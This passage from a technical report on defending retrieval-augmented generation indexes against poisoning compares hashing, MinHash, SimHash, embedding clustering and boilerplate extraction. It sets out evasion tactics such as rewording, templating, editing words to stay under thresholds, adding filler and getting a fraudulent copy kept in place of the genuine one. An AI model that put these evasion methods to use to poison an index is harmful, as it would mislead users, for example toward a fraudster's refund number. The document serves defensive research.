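Zou and colleagues tested their own attack against a filter that computed the SHA-256 hash of every text and removed texts with the same hash. They used 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, with collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they added five malicious passages to the collection, and the system retrieved five texts. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, both with and without the filter.

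The filter failed because the malicious passages weren't exact copies. GPT-4 had written each one separately, at a setting that makes the wording vary. The experiment shows how easily an attacker can avoid exact duplication, but it didn't test the filter against an attacker who pastes the same text many times.

The success rates are dated because Zou and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, and the attack succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets. The paper tested seven defences, none of them a duplicate filter. A newer language model wouldn't make the filter work any better, because the filter acts on the texts before any model reads them.

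*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) includes a test with real duplicates. The attack adds image-text pairs to an index, and in one version all the pairs aimed at a question have the same image. Removing pairs with duplicate images cut the attack success rate from 98% to 54% on one dataset and from 96% to 78% on another. The attack often still succeeded because one pair per question survived the filter. In a second version, the images all differed slightly and the filter had no effect.

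Templated copies also get past an exact filter. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model refuse to answer. The malicious texts share a format but combine different pieces, so each has a different SHA-256 hash. Attackers have good reason to vary their copies this way because, according to *POISONCRAFT* (2025), exact filtering before indexing is common practice.

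### Shingles and MinHash

Finding lightly edited copies requires a measure that changes only slightly when the text changes slightly. One option is the Jaccard similarity of two texts' shingles. A shingle is a run of consecutive words, so the three-word shingles of the Halden notice are "to get a", "get a refund", "a refund for" and so on, 13 in all. Shingles preserve word order, unlike a set of single words.

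They are also more sensitive to edits. Adding "please" removes two of the 13 shingles and creates three new ones. The two versions then share 11 of 16 distinct shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.94 for single words. The templated copy shares 9 of 17 with the original, a similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for single words. The reworded copy shares none.

Calculating this for every pair of documents takes too long. A million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Leskovec (2025) estimates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, that comparing them all would take five days at a million comparisons per second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

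MinHash shortens each comparison by replacing a document's shingles with a short signature. It applies each of, say, 100 hash functions to every shingle in the document and keeps the smallest result from each function. The signature is the list of these 100 values.

For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity. The original Halden notice and the templated copy have 17 distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest value. The documents have the same minimum if one of the 9 shared shingles gets it, but not if one of the other 8 does, because only one document contains that shingle. The chance of a match is therefore 9/17.

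The share of matching values in two signatures therefore estimates the Jaccard similarity J. With k hash functions, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k). For a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 functions and 0.05 with 64, the number used in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text.

### Banding

Signatures make each comparison faster, but there are still 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. Banding avoids most of them. The software cuts each signature into b bands of r values and hashes each band. Two documents become a candidate pair if they match on at least one whole band, and the software compares only candidate pairs.

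If two documents have a Jaccard similarity of s, they match on all r values of a given band with probability s^r. They fail to match on that band with probability 1 − s^r, and on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that they become a candidate pair is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec uses 20 bands of 5. At a similarity of 0.8, the chance of matching on one band is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and the chance of missing all 20 is 0.672²⁰ = 0.00035, so 99.96% of such pairs become candidates. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of 4, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes multilingual training data, uses 14 bands of 8. The formula gives these results:

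| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 16 bands of 4 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 6.5% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.98% | 92% |

Longer bands produce fewer false candidates but miss more real copies. A defence can use shorter bands, because a false candidate adds only one comparison, while a missed copy makes the group look smaller than it is.

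After banding, *SomaliWeb v1* calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and requires at least 0.80. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a stricter check that also requires an edit similarity above 0.8, based on how many changes turn one text into the other.

#### How many edits get past the check

A threshold of 0.8 allows very few edits. The table assumes that the attacker replaces evenly spaced words in a 100-word passage with no repeated shingles.

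| Words replaced | Jaccard similarity (three-word shingles) | Chance of becoming a candidate (20 bands of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.83 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.6% |

Replacing four words is enough to bring the similarity below 0.8. With five-word shingles, which *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* uses, replacing three is enough. Banding would still have proposed these pairs as candidates, but the later similarity check rejects them, so the edited copies are not grouped.

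These thresholds come from projects that clean training data, where a false match deletes a useful document. A defence that counts copies without deleting them can use a lower threshold, perhaps 0.5. That would catch an attacker who replaces ten words, provided the bands are short enough for the pair to be compared, but it would also produce more false matches among legitimate documents with standard wording.

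A lower threshold doesn't help much with reworded copies. Their average similarity in Lee and Kim's benchmark is 0.32. At that similarity, each pair has about a 6.5% chance of becoming a candidate with 20 bands of 5. Twenty such copies form 190 pairs, of which about 12 would become candidates, and a similarity check at 0.8 would reject all 12.

MinHash would probably also have missed the passages in Zou and colleagues' attack. In the version that needs no access to the retriever, each passage starts with the target question, followed by about 30 words of false information. Two passages that share only the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" have 4 of 64 shingles in common, a similarity of 0.06. Hashing each sentence separately would group them by the question, but it would also group legitimate pages that answer the same frequently asked question.

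An attacker who knows the hash functions can test drafts until no band matches. The operator can prevent this by choosing the functions at random and keeping them secret. The attacker can still calculate the Jaccard similarity of two drafts, but can't tell whether they will match on a band.

#### From pairs to clusters

The software then joins matching pairs into clusters. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses connected components, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C don't match. This helps against an attacker who edits each copy a little more than the last, but it can also link unrelated documents through a chain of partial matches. Yang and colleagues avoid connected components because text repeated across many documents would create enormous clusters.

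If neighbouring passages from one document overlap by half, their Jaccard similarity is about one-third, and about 8% of these pairs become candidates with 20 bands of 5. The exact similarity check rejects them at a threshold of 0.8, but a defence with a much lower threshold should ignore pairs from the same document.

In an ordinary collection, most clusters are small. *SomaliWeb v1* reports 82,679 clusters among about 1.08 million documents, containing 196,575 documents at an average of 2.4 each. A cluster of twenty would be unusual there, although the average gives little information about the size of the largest legitimate clusters.

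### SimHash

SimHash instead stores one short value per document, often 64 bits. It hashes each word or shingle to 64 bits. At each bit position, it adds 1 for every hash with a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every hash with a 0. The document's bit at that position is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

For example, with 4-bit hashes, "refund" might be 1011, "heater" 0010 and "call" 1001. The totals are +1, −3, +1 and +1, so the document's value is 1011. If "kettle", with hash 1100, replaces "heater", the totals become +3, −1, −1 and +1, and the value is 1001. The Hamming distance between the two values, which is the number of positions at which they differ, is 1. SimHash values of two similar texts differ at only a few positions, while their SHA-256 values differ at about half.

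A common rule treats two documents as near-duplicates if their 64-bit hashes differ in at most 3 bits. The software can find such pairs quickly by dividing each hash into four 16-bit blocks. Three differing bits can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and the software only needs to compare documents with a matching block.

This rule works better for long pages than for short passages. If every distinct word counts equally, replacing one of 70 distinct words in a passage changes about 3.0 bits of its hash on average and breaks the match more than a third of the time. On a page with 400 distinct words, the same edit changes about 1.3 bits on average.

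SimHash is better for long documents when storage is limited, or when some words should count more than others, since the software can add a word's weight instead of 1. MinHash is better for an index of short passages because its threshold is a Jaccard similarity, which the operator can choose freely and check exactly.

### Cost at scale

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time banding saves. Comparing the MinHash signatures of all pairs in a collection of three million web documents took five days on a 32-core machine. Banding took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates, defined as pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Graphics processors can speed this up further. *SEDD* (2025) reports that an existing program took about 17 minutes to process 100 GB of news text on four graphics processors, 20 times faster than the version for ordinary processors.

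Yang and colleagues processed 2.5 billion documents in about five hours on eight servers, or roughly seven seconds per million. Their index uses 128 bytes per document with 16 bands, or 256 bytes if the operator wants to be able to withdraw a source later. A conventional in-memory table needed about 6.5 KB per document, which is 6.5 GB for an index of a million passages. That fits on an ordinary server, so most operators won't need a specialised system.

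Banding slows down when documents keep arriving, because each new one may match bands that many earlier documents share. Bore and colleagues address this with a graph that links each document to similar ones. At 30 million documents, their system found 94–97% of the duplicates that banding found and was up to eight times as fast.

The share of new documents that match an older one also rises as a collection grows. When Yang and colleagues added their 2.5 billion documents in 100 batches, the system removed about 2% of the first batch as duplicates and about 40% of the last batches. In a large, old index, a match with an earlier document is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

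### Which copy to keep

After grouping documents into a cluster, the software usually keeps one as the representative and hides or deletes the rest. An attacker who can influence which document it keeps can use the defence to remove a genuine document.

Suppose Halden publishes a 100-word refund notice, and the fraudster copies it and changes only the telephone number. The two notices have a similarity of 0.94, so they fall into the same cluster. If the software keeps only the fraudster's copy, customers never see the genuine number. The defence then makes this one malicious document more damaging, because the genuine notice would otherwise have appeared next to it.

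The usual rules for choosing a representative differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them:

- Keeping the highest-ranked copy is the riskiest, because attackers write their documents to rank highly. Zou and colleagues put the target question at the start of each passage for exactly this purpose.
- Keeping the longest copy is little better, since the fraudster can add a sentence.
- Keeping the earliest copy works if the operator uses its own record of arrival times. A date in the document is useless because the attacker can write any date. Even with reliable records, the genuine notice may lose its place if Halden revises it and the index treats the revision as new.
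- Keeping the copy from the most trusted source is the safest when the operator has a reliable list of sources, but many indexes have no such list, and an attacker may edit a page on a trusted wiki.

Yang and colleagues keep the first copy to arrive. Within a batch, they keep the copy whose file name and row number sort first. This makes the results repeatable, as their application requires, but in an index that accepts uploads, an attacker who could choose file names might always get their copy kept over others in the same batch.

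A sensible order for choosing which copy to keep is trusted source first, then arrival time. The software should also compare the details that differ within a cluster. If two notices are nearly identical but give different telephone numbers, web addresses or bank accounts, neither should replace the other until somebody has checked which is right.

Deleting the other copies also makes mistakes hard to reverse. Yang and colleagues' system can withdraw a whole source from the index in as little as two milliseconds, but this doesn't restore documents it had already rejected for matching that source. To recover them, the operator has to process the affected batches again. In the Halden example, deleting the fraudster's notice would leave the index with no refund notice unless the operator had kept the genuine one.

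The software also needs to count the copies. If twenty arrive and it keeps one without a count, the cluster has a size of 1 and looks harmless. Systems for cleaning training data often lose this count. For instance, Yang and colleagues' index stores each band hash once per batch, however many documents produced it.

The number of copies in a cluster is hard to interpret without knowing their sources. Twenty copies of a refund notice are probably legitimate if they came from twenty established retailers over two years, but they need investigating if they came from three new accounts within an hour. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* labels each document with its source before clustering, so the sources in each cluster can be counted. A defence should also record each copy's arrival time, submitting account, exact hash, and any text that differs from the cluster's representative document. The operator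 can keep all this outside the search index so that the copies don't take up places in the results.

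## Finding reworded copies by embedding similarity

Text hashing doesn't group the reworded Halden notice with the original, but their embeddings should be close because both texts tell the reader to ring the same number for a refund. But legitimate passages on the same subject also have similar embeddings, so a similarity threshold low enough to link most reworded copies will also link some legitimate passages.

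### Linking similar passages

For each passage, the software searches for the passages with the nearest embeddings. It links two passages if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, adds the links from text hashing, and joins linked passages into clusters. An index that supports embedding search already stores the embeddings, so most of the extra work is the search.

*Institutional Books* (2026) applies these steps to pictures from digitised books, but they also work for text. An approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds most close matches without comparing every pair, returns up to 30 neighbours for each picture. The software keeps neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.86 and joins them into clusters.

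The project's threshold is a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.14. In a tool that uses straight-line distance, the same number would set a much stricter threshold, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The software should group exact copies before it searches for reworded ones. Suppose an attacker adds forty exact copies of each of two wordings, and the software looks up each passage's 30 nearest neighbours. Identical copies fill every list, so the software never compares the two wordings. If the search includes only one passage from each group of exact copies, the two wordings can appear in each other's lists.

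Projects that clean training data often save time by comparing passages only within parts of the collection. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a report on a theorem-proving system, splits its problems into chunks of 5,000 that overlap by 100 and searches within each chunk. If a defence did this with passages in order of arrival, an attacker could evade it by spacing the copies more than 5,000 passages apart. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, first sorts documents by embedding into 1,000 groups and compares them within each group. This is harder to exploit, although two copies near a boundary may still fall into different groups.

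*ManufactuBERT* also represents a long document by the average of its passages' embeddings, which can hide a copied passage. If two ten-passage documents share one passage and all their other passages are unrelated (cosine similarity 0), their averages have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. A defence should compare individual passages instead.

Text-hash links are still useful here because they don't depend on the encoder and can recover edited copies that an approximate search misses. Gyawali, Anastasiou and Knoth (2020), in *Deduplication of Scholarly Documents using Locality Sensitive Hashing and Word Embeddings*, combined SimHash with embeddings and set the thresholds on labelled examples. The combination was 90.3% accurate on 100,000 document records, half of which were duplicates. In an index with few copies, the same error rate on honest documents would produce many more false alarms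 for each copy found.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Several projects use a cosine threshold of about 0.85, including *ManufactuBERT* and *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). The latter uses it to merge differently worded names for the same concept, and notes that the value was chosen without a formal test. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which describes a way to generate variants of test questions, calls 0.85 a widely recognised cutoff, but two of the works it cites as support were published in 2003 and 2011, long before current encoders.

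The same cosine similarity can mean very different things with different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above. The table shows how many pairs each encoder gave a cosine similarity of 0.8 or above, and how many of those pairs also had a human rating of 0.8 or above.

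| Encoder | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those that people rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so their similarity scores differ mostly in scale. Training pushes embeddings into a narrow region whose size depends on the encoder. With E5, even sentences that people consider barely related can have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

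Tacheny corrected for this by fitting an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosine similarities to the human rating scale. At a converted threshold of 0.8, 79% to 86% of the accepted pairs had human ratings of at least 0.8 across the encoders. The conversion makes a threshold easier to interpret and transfer, but it doesn't help an encoder separate copies from honest passages, because an increasing function doesn't change the order of the pairs.

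The converted values also shifted on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold using pairs from their own index, and set it again after changing the encoder. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) found a similar problem with program code, where the best thresholds for different models differed by a factor of up to 1.73.

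To choose a threshold, the operator can collect pairs of honest passages on the same topic, have a language model reword some passages and pair each with its original, and count how many pairs of each kind are linked at each candidate threshold. The honest sample has to be large. If 0.2% of honest pairs are falsely linked, a sample of 500 pairs contains one false link on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

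### From links to clusters

Connected components, the simplest way to form clusters, can merge texts that are not alike. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the index contains three documents about Halden heaters:

- A is the fake refund notice.
- B is a forum post about refunds and repairs.
- C is an honest repair guide.

Documents A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.92, B and C have 0.91, and A and C have 0.72. The software links A to B and B to C, so all three form one cluster, although the similarity between A and C is well below the threshold. If two links each have a cosine similarity of t, the documents at the two ends can have a similarity as low as 2t² − 1, which is 0.62 at a threshold of 0.90. Longer chains can join documents that are even less similar. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a picture of a cat that changes into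 a dog through small steps, each of which passes as a near-duplicate.

In the Halden example, the legitimate repair guide now belongs to a suspicious cluster and may lose its place in the results. An attacker could write a document like B to cause this.

#### Average linkage

Average-linkage clustering starts with every document in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The similarity of two clusters is the average similarity over all pairs with one document from each, and merging stops when no average reaches the threshold. Here the software merges A and B first, at 0.92. The average similarity of C to the pair is (0.72 + 0.91)/2 = 0.815, which is below 0.90, so C stays in its own cluster.

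Small differences in similarity can change the result. If the similarity between B and C were 0.93 instead of 0.91, the software would merge those two first and leave the fake notice unmerged.

With embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between two clusters equals the dot product of their mean embeddings, so the software can store one mean per cluster instead of revisiting every pair. It can also run average linkage separately inside each connected component. If the average similarity between two clusters reaches the threshold, at least one pair of documents across them must reach it too, so both clusters are in the same component, provided the neighbour search found every link.

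Average linkage has the opposite weakness to connected components and can split a real group of copies. Suppose an attacker writes six versions of a notice, each a rewording of the one before. Neighbouring versions have a cosine similarity of 0.91, and all other pairs have 0.82. Connected components put all six in one cluster. Average linkage can group them into three pairs and then stop, because the average similarity between neighbouring pairs is (0.91 + 3 × 0.82)/4 = 0.84, which is too low to merge them. A defence based on cluster size would then be applied to three clusters of two.

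A reasonable compromise is to form connected components first and then split each one where its links are sparse, as the image system does. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such methods help. It compares eleven ways of grouping records that belong to the same person. Methods that look for groups with many links inside and few links between them reduced errors by up to 66% compared with connected components. The study didn't test average linkage, and it tuned the methods on data with known answers, which an operator would have to create first.

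#### Mixing different kinds of link

Adding links of another kind can also merge clusters that should be separate. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied passages from six collections. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest component contained 1.31% of all passages when only near-duplicates were linked, 1.56% when only passages from the same document were linked, and 98.80% when both kinds of link were used.

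When passages are also linked for being in the same document, a single sentence shared by two documents puts all the passages from both into one cluster. The effect was strong in two of the six collections and weak in some others. A defence should therefore cluster passages by similarity alone and count the documents in each cluster afterwards. Combining text-hash links with embedding links is less risky because both indicate similar text, but the software should record each link's type so that a reviewer can see why passages were clustered together.

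### The polymorphic sybil benchmark

Lee and Kim tested how well text and embedding filters detect reworded copies. Their benchmark, released in July 2026, contains 3,145 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had a language model write six passages supporting it. They chose six so that the attacker's passages would take up most of the top ten.

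The prompt included instructions to vary the wording and avoid verbatim copies, and a further step paraphrased the passages. If any two passages in a group had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, the software regenerated the group. An earlier stage applied a stricter limit of 0.6.

A second, larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checked whether the passages supported the intended wrong answer. Lee and Kim discarded a group if three or more of its six passages supported only the correct answer, which left 2,982 groups. They read 100 of these themselves and judged that in 92 of them, most of the passages supported the wrong answer.

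For comparison, they made groups of six nearly identical passages for 500 of the questions and ran the same filters on both kinds of group. They also measured how often each embedding threshold wrongly matched two legitimate passages on the same topic.

| Filter | Threshold | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap (Jaccard) | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
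| E5 cosine | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| E5 cosine | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| E5 cosine | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The token-overlap filter failed partly because Lee and Kim had already removed groups whose overlap exceeded its threshold. The result still shows that an attacker can stay within that threshold using a small, freely available model.

Of the three embedding thresholds, 0.95 is the best compromise. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 makes false matches nine times as common but raises detection from 2.0% to 85.8%. Lowering it from there to 0.90 makes false matches nearly seven times as common and raises detection by only 13 percentage points. The commonly used threshold of 0.85 would match at least 12.1% of honest same-topic pairs with this encoder.

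Two other filters caught nearly all groups of both kinds. One flagged text that GPT-2, an early language model, predicted easily, and the other checked whether at least one malicious passage stayed in the results after the question was reworded. Lee and Kim give no false-positive rates for either filter. Ordinary encyclopedia text is often easy to predict, and a relevant, legitimate passage should also stay in the results when the question is reworded, so the high detection rates are weak evidence that the filters are useful.

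#### What the rates mean for ten results

The detection rates in the table are per group, but the false-positive rates are per pair. A query with ten results has 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten passages are honest and on the same topic, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one false link is

1 − (1 − f)^45

where f is the false-positive rate for one pair.

| E5 threshold | False links expected among 45 pairs | Chance of at least one |
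|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

At 0.95, more than half of such queries would contain a false link even without an attack. Real pairs aren't independent, because if A resembles both B and C, B and C probably resemble each other. False links therefore tend to be concentrated in fewer queries, with more in each. Either way, a single link between two results is weak evidence of an attack.

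The detection rates may also overstate how well the software can measure a cluster's size. A group of six passages has 15 pairs. If one matching pair is enough to flag the group, a detection rate of 85.8% requires only about 12% of pairs to match, assuming matches are independent. That is about two links per group, too few to join all six passages. The true share is probably higher, since matches within a group tend to occur together, but a defence that relies on cluster size depends on how many copies end up in the same cluster, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

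#### The effect on answers

Lee and Kim also compared how the two kinds of copy affect answers. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of the 500 questions: the six malicious ones, two that supported the correct answer, and two others from the search results. Fixing the passages kept any difference in how well the two kinds of copy rank from affecting the comparison.

| Outcome | Near-identical copies | Reworded copies |
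|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Reworded copies led to the attacker's answer 5.7 times as often as copies that kept the same wording, a difference of 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). A defence that only compares wording would therefore remove only the less persuasive copies.

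However, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers with near-identical copies than with reworded ones, mostly because it declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from answering correctly may not need to reword the copies.

The comparison is limited in how far it applies for three reasons. It always used six malicious passages, so it can't show how the effect changes with two copies or twenty. It also always combined them with two supporting and two other passages, and Lee and Kim note that the size of the difference depends on this mix. Finally, it tested only one model, and the news experiment by Metales and colleagues showed that rewording affects models differently.

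Lee and Kim tested reworded copies more widely. When the passages had to compete for places in the results, about four of the six typically reached the top ten. Five models gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of the questions, compared with about 1% without an attack. Forced placement therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate the effect of reworded copies much, but no such check exists for near-identical copies. All five models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, are now old.

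#### Why removing duplicates may not be enough

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested a similar attack on smaller models, with three differently worded passages per question and five retrieved results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 58% of the questions for which at least one malicious passage was retrieved. Removing results with similar embeddings hardly changed this. The success rate was similar, at 53%, for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model.

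Even a perfect duplicate filter would have had a limited effect if it kept one passage from each group. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the question and the legitimate passages the same and varied only the number of malicious passages. The model gave the attacker's answer to 6% of questions with no malicious passages, 48% with one, 54% with two and 58% with three. The first malicious passage accounted for most of the increase, so detecting a group of copies is more useful for deciding to distrust all of them than for reducing them to one.

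The 48% for a single passage is much higher than the 4.0% that Lee and Kim found for six near-identical copies. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a smaller model, fewer results and a looser test of whether an answer matched, and they didn't guarantee that any result supported the correct answer. Still, 4.0% is clearly not a general estimate of the harm identical copies can do.

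### Scanning a whole index

False links become a bigger problem when the software clusters a whole index. Suppose 100 honest passages cover the same topic. They form 4,950 pairs, so a false-positive rate of 1.8% links about 89 pairs, an average of 1.8 links per passage. In a random network with this many links, about 72 of the 100 passages end up in one connected component. At 0.2%, there are only about ten links, and most clusters are pairs. Real links are not random, but the example shows how a threshold that looks acceptable for single pairs can produce large clusters of honest documents.

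*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by flagging only the documents that belong to a clique, a group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only unusually strong links. In the Halden example, it would not flag A, B and C together, because A and C have no link.

The software derives the threshold from the index itself by sampling half the links and taking their mean similarity plus 2.5 standard deviations, so the threshold adapts to the scale of each encoder. However, many malicious copies could raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Habler and colleagues avoid this problem for hub rates by using the median.

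Jin and colleagues tested the method on six collections. On average, it wrongly flagged 1.9% of legitimate documents. It missed 5.7% of the malicious documents from the version of Zou and colleagues' attack that needs no access to the retriever. It missed 34.2% of those from the version that optimises each document against the retriever, because these documents resemble one another less.

Even a false-positive rate of 1.9% can mean many wrongly flagged documents. In the Natural Questions collection, the method flagged about 48,000 of the 2.68 million legitimate documents (1.8%) and about 450 of the 500 malicious ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents was malicious.

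Jin and colleagues found that removing all the flagged documents cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. The removal had little effect on the system's usefulness, because other documents contained the same information. A company's index may have less repetition. If Halden's only pages about refunds are three similar ones, a scan that deletes all three leaves customers without an answer.

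An attacker can try to evade the method by using fewer documents or making them less similar. Jin and colleagues found that this sometimes evaded detection but made the attack less successful. Two documents per question can't form a clique of three on their own, however similar they are, and two copies were enough to sway the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

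## Separating boilerplate from content

Unrelated pages can look like copies if they share a lot of boilerplate, meaning text repeated across many documents that isn't specific to any of them. Copies of a planted claim can also look different from each other if each is surrounded by different filler. Filtering out boilerplate and filler before comparing pages reduces both errors, but the filter may also discard a text as boilerplate if an attacker repeats it often enough.

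### How boilerplate changes similarity

Suppose two unrelated pages on a retailer's site share 80 boilerplate shingles (runs of consecutive words), and each has 20 shingles of its own. Two attack pages contain the same 80 and share 15 of their other 20.

| Pair | Similarity with boilerplate | Similarity without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pages | 80/120 = 0.67 | 0/40 = 0 |
| Attack pages | 95/105 = 0.90 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

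Before removal, a threshold of 0.8 separates the two pairs only because the pages have a moderate amount of boilerplate. With more than 160 shared boilerplate shingles, the unrelated pages would also exceed 0.8. After removal, the amount of boilerplate makes no difference, but the attack pages score below 0.8, so detection gets worse unless the operator lowers the threshold. A lower threshold, perhaps 0.5, would still exclude the unrelated pages because they now score 0.

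Filler can hide copies. If two pages contain the same 20-shingle notice and each adds 80 different shingles of filler, their Jaccard similarity is 20/180, or 0.11. Without the filler, it is 1. A filter can remove filler that the attacker took from common web text, but not filler the attacker wrote specifically for these pages. Comparing paragraphs separately helps with original filler, provided the notice has its own paragraph.

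Shingling can mistake different pages for near-duplicates when they share boilerplate. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, ran it on 1.6 billion web pages and had a person check 1,910 of the pairs it returned. Only 38% were real near-duplicates. The share was 86% for pairs on different sites but 34% for pairs on the same site, where pages often have the same boilerplate and differ only in the main item. One genetics database supplied 19% of the pairs in a larger sample. Its pages had 200 to 400 words and differed in only 10 to 30 of them, and none of its pairs that the reviewer checked were near-duplicates.

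Under Henzinger's strict standard, matching two shopping pages with different products as near-duplicates counted as an error. Matching templated attack pages for heaters and kettles would also have counted as an error, so the figures don't measure how well shingling finds attacks.

Boilerplate also affects embeddings, since an encoder represents the whole passage, including any disclaimer. The software should remove boilerplate before computing the embeddings it uses for grouping. The search index should keep the full text, because a customer may ask about the disclaimer.

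### Extracting the main text

An extractor takes the HTML of a web page and tries to return only the main text. Most extractors use rules about tags, text length and link density, while some newer ones use a small language model.

Programs that extract the main text from web pages work well on articles and much less well on other pages. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 extractors on 1,497 pages of seven types, comparing the extracted words with a reference text. It scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted words that belong to the main text) and recall (the share of the main text that the extractor found). Trafilatura, a widely used extractor, scored 0.92 on articles, 0.58 on forums and 0.56 on product pages. Foley's own extractor scored 0.93, 0.79 and 0.67 on the same types and had the best overall score.

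The low forum scores matter for security because some extractors treat anything marked as a comment as boilerplate and discard users' posts. If the index contains the posts but the duplicate check runs on the extracted text, an attacker can paste the same notice into a hundred threads and the check will never compare the copies.

Foley also marked short pieces of boilerplate on each page and counted how many each extractor let through. Trafilatura let through 6.6% and Resiliparse, another common choice, 22.8%. Goose3 let through only 2.4%, but it missed half of the marked pieces of main text.

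Extractors that use a language model may do better, though estimates of the gain differ. *AICC* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.82 for MinerU-HTML, the extractor it presents, and 0.64 for Trafilatura. Foley reports 0.83 and 0.79, using different pages and a measure that ignores word order. In Foley's test, MinerU-HTML took 1.6 seconds per page on a data-centre graphics processor, while Trafilatura took 0.1 seconds on a single machine with an ordinary processor.

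#### The effect on finding duplicates

Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, tested whether extraction helps find copies. They collected pairs of web pages that declared the same canonical URL, the address a page names as its main version. For the full text and for each of four extractors, they sampled 100 pairs spread evenly over the range of similarity scores, and two people judged whether users would get the same information from both pages. The table shows the results when pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9, measured on eight-word shingles, count as matches. Precision is the share of matches that were real near-duplicates, and recall is the share of real near-duplicates that matched.

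| Text compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full page text | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Justext | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Jericho | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Trafilatura | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Boilerpipe | 0.61 | 0.59 |

When the software compared the full text, nearly every match was correct, but it missed about three-quarters of the near-duplicates. Removing boilerplate with Boilerpipe more than doubled recall, but 39% of the matches were then wrong. Justext and Jericho barely changed the results.

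The wrong matches are surprising, since removing boilerplate should improve precision. The main reason seems to be the extractors' mistakes. For about a quarter of all pairs, the texts that Trafilatura and Boilerpipe extracted from the two pages had nothing in common, even though most of these pages should have had similar content. Fröbe and colleagues also looked at the pairs where extraction had changed the similarity most, and the full-text score was right for nearly all of them. A defence that computes both scores should therefore use the full-text score when the two disagree sharply, or send the pair to a reviewer.

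This test probably understates the benefit of extraction. Extraction should prevent the most false matches among unrelated pages that share a template, but the sample is unlikely to contain many of these because the owners of the pages had declared them to be versions of one page.

### Removing frequent text

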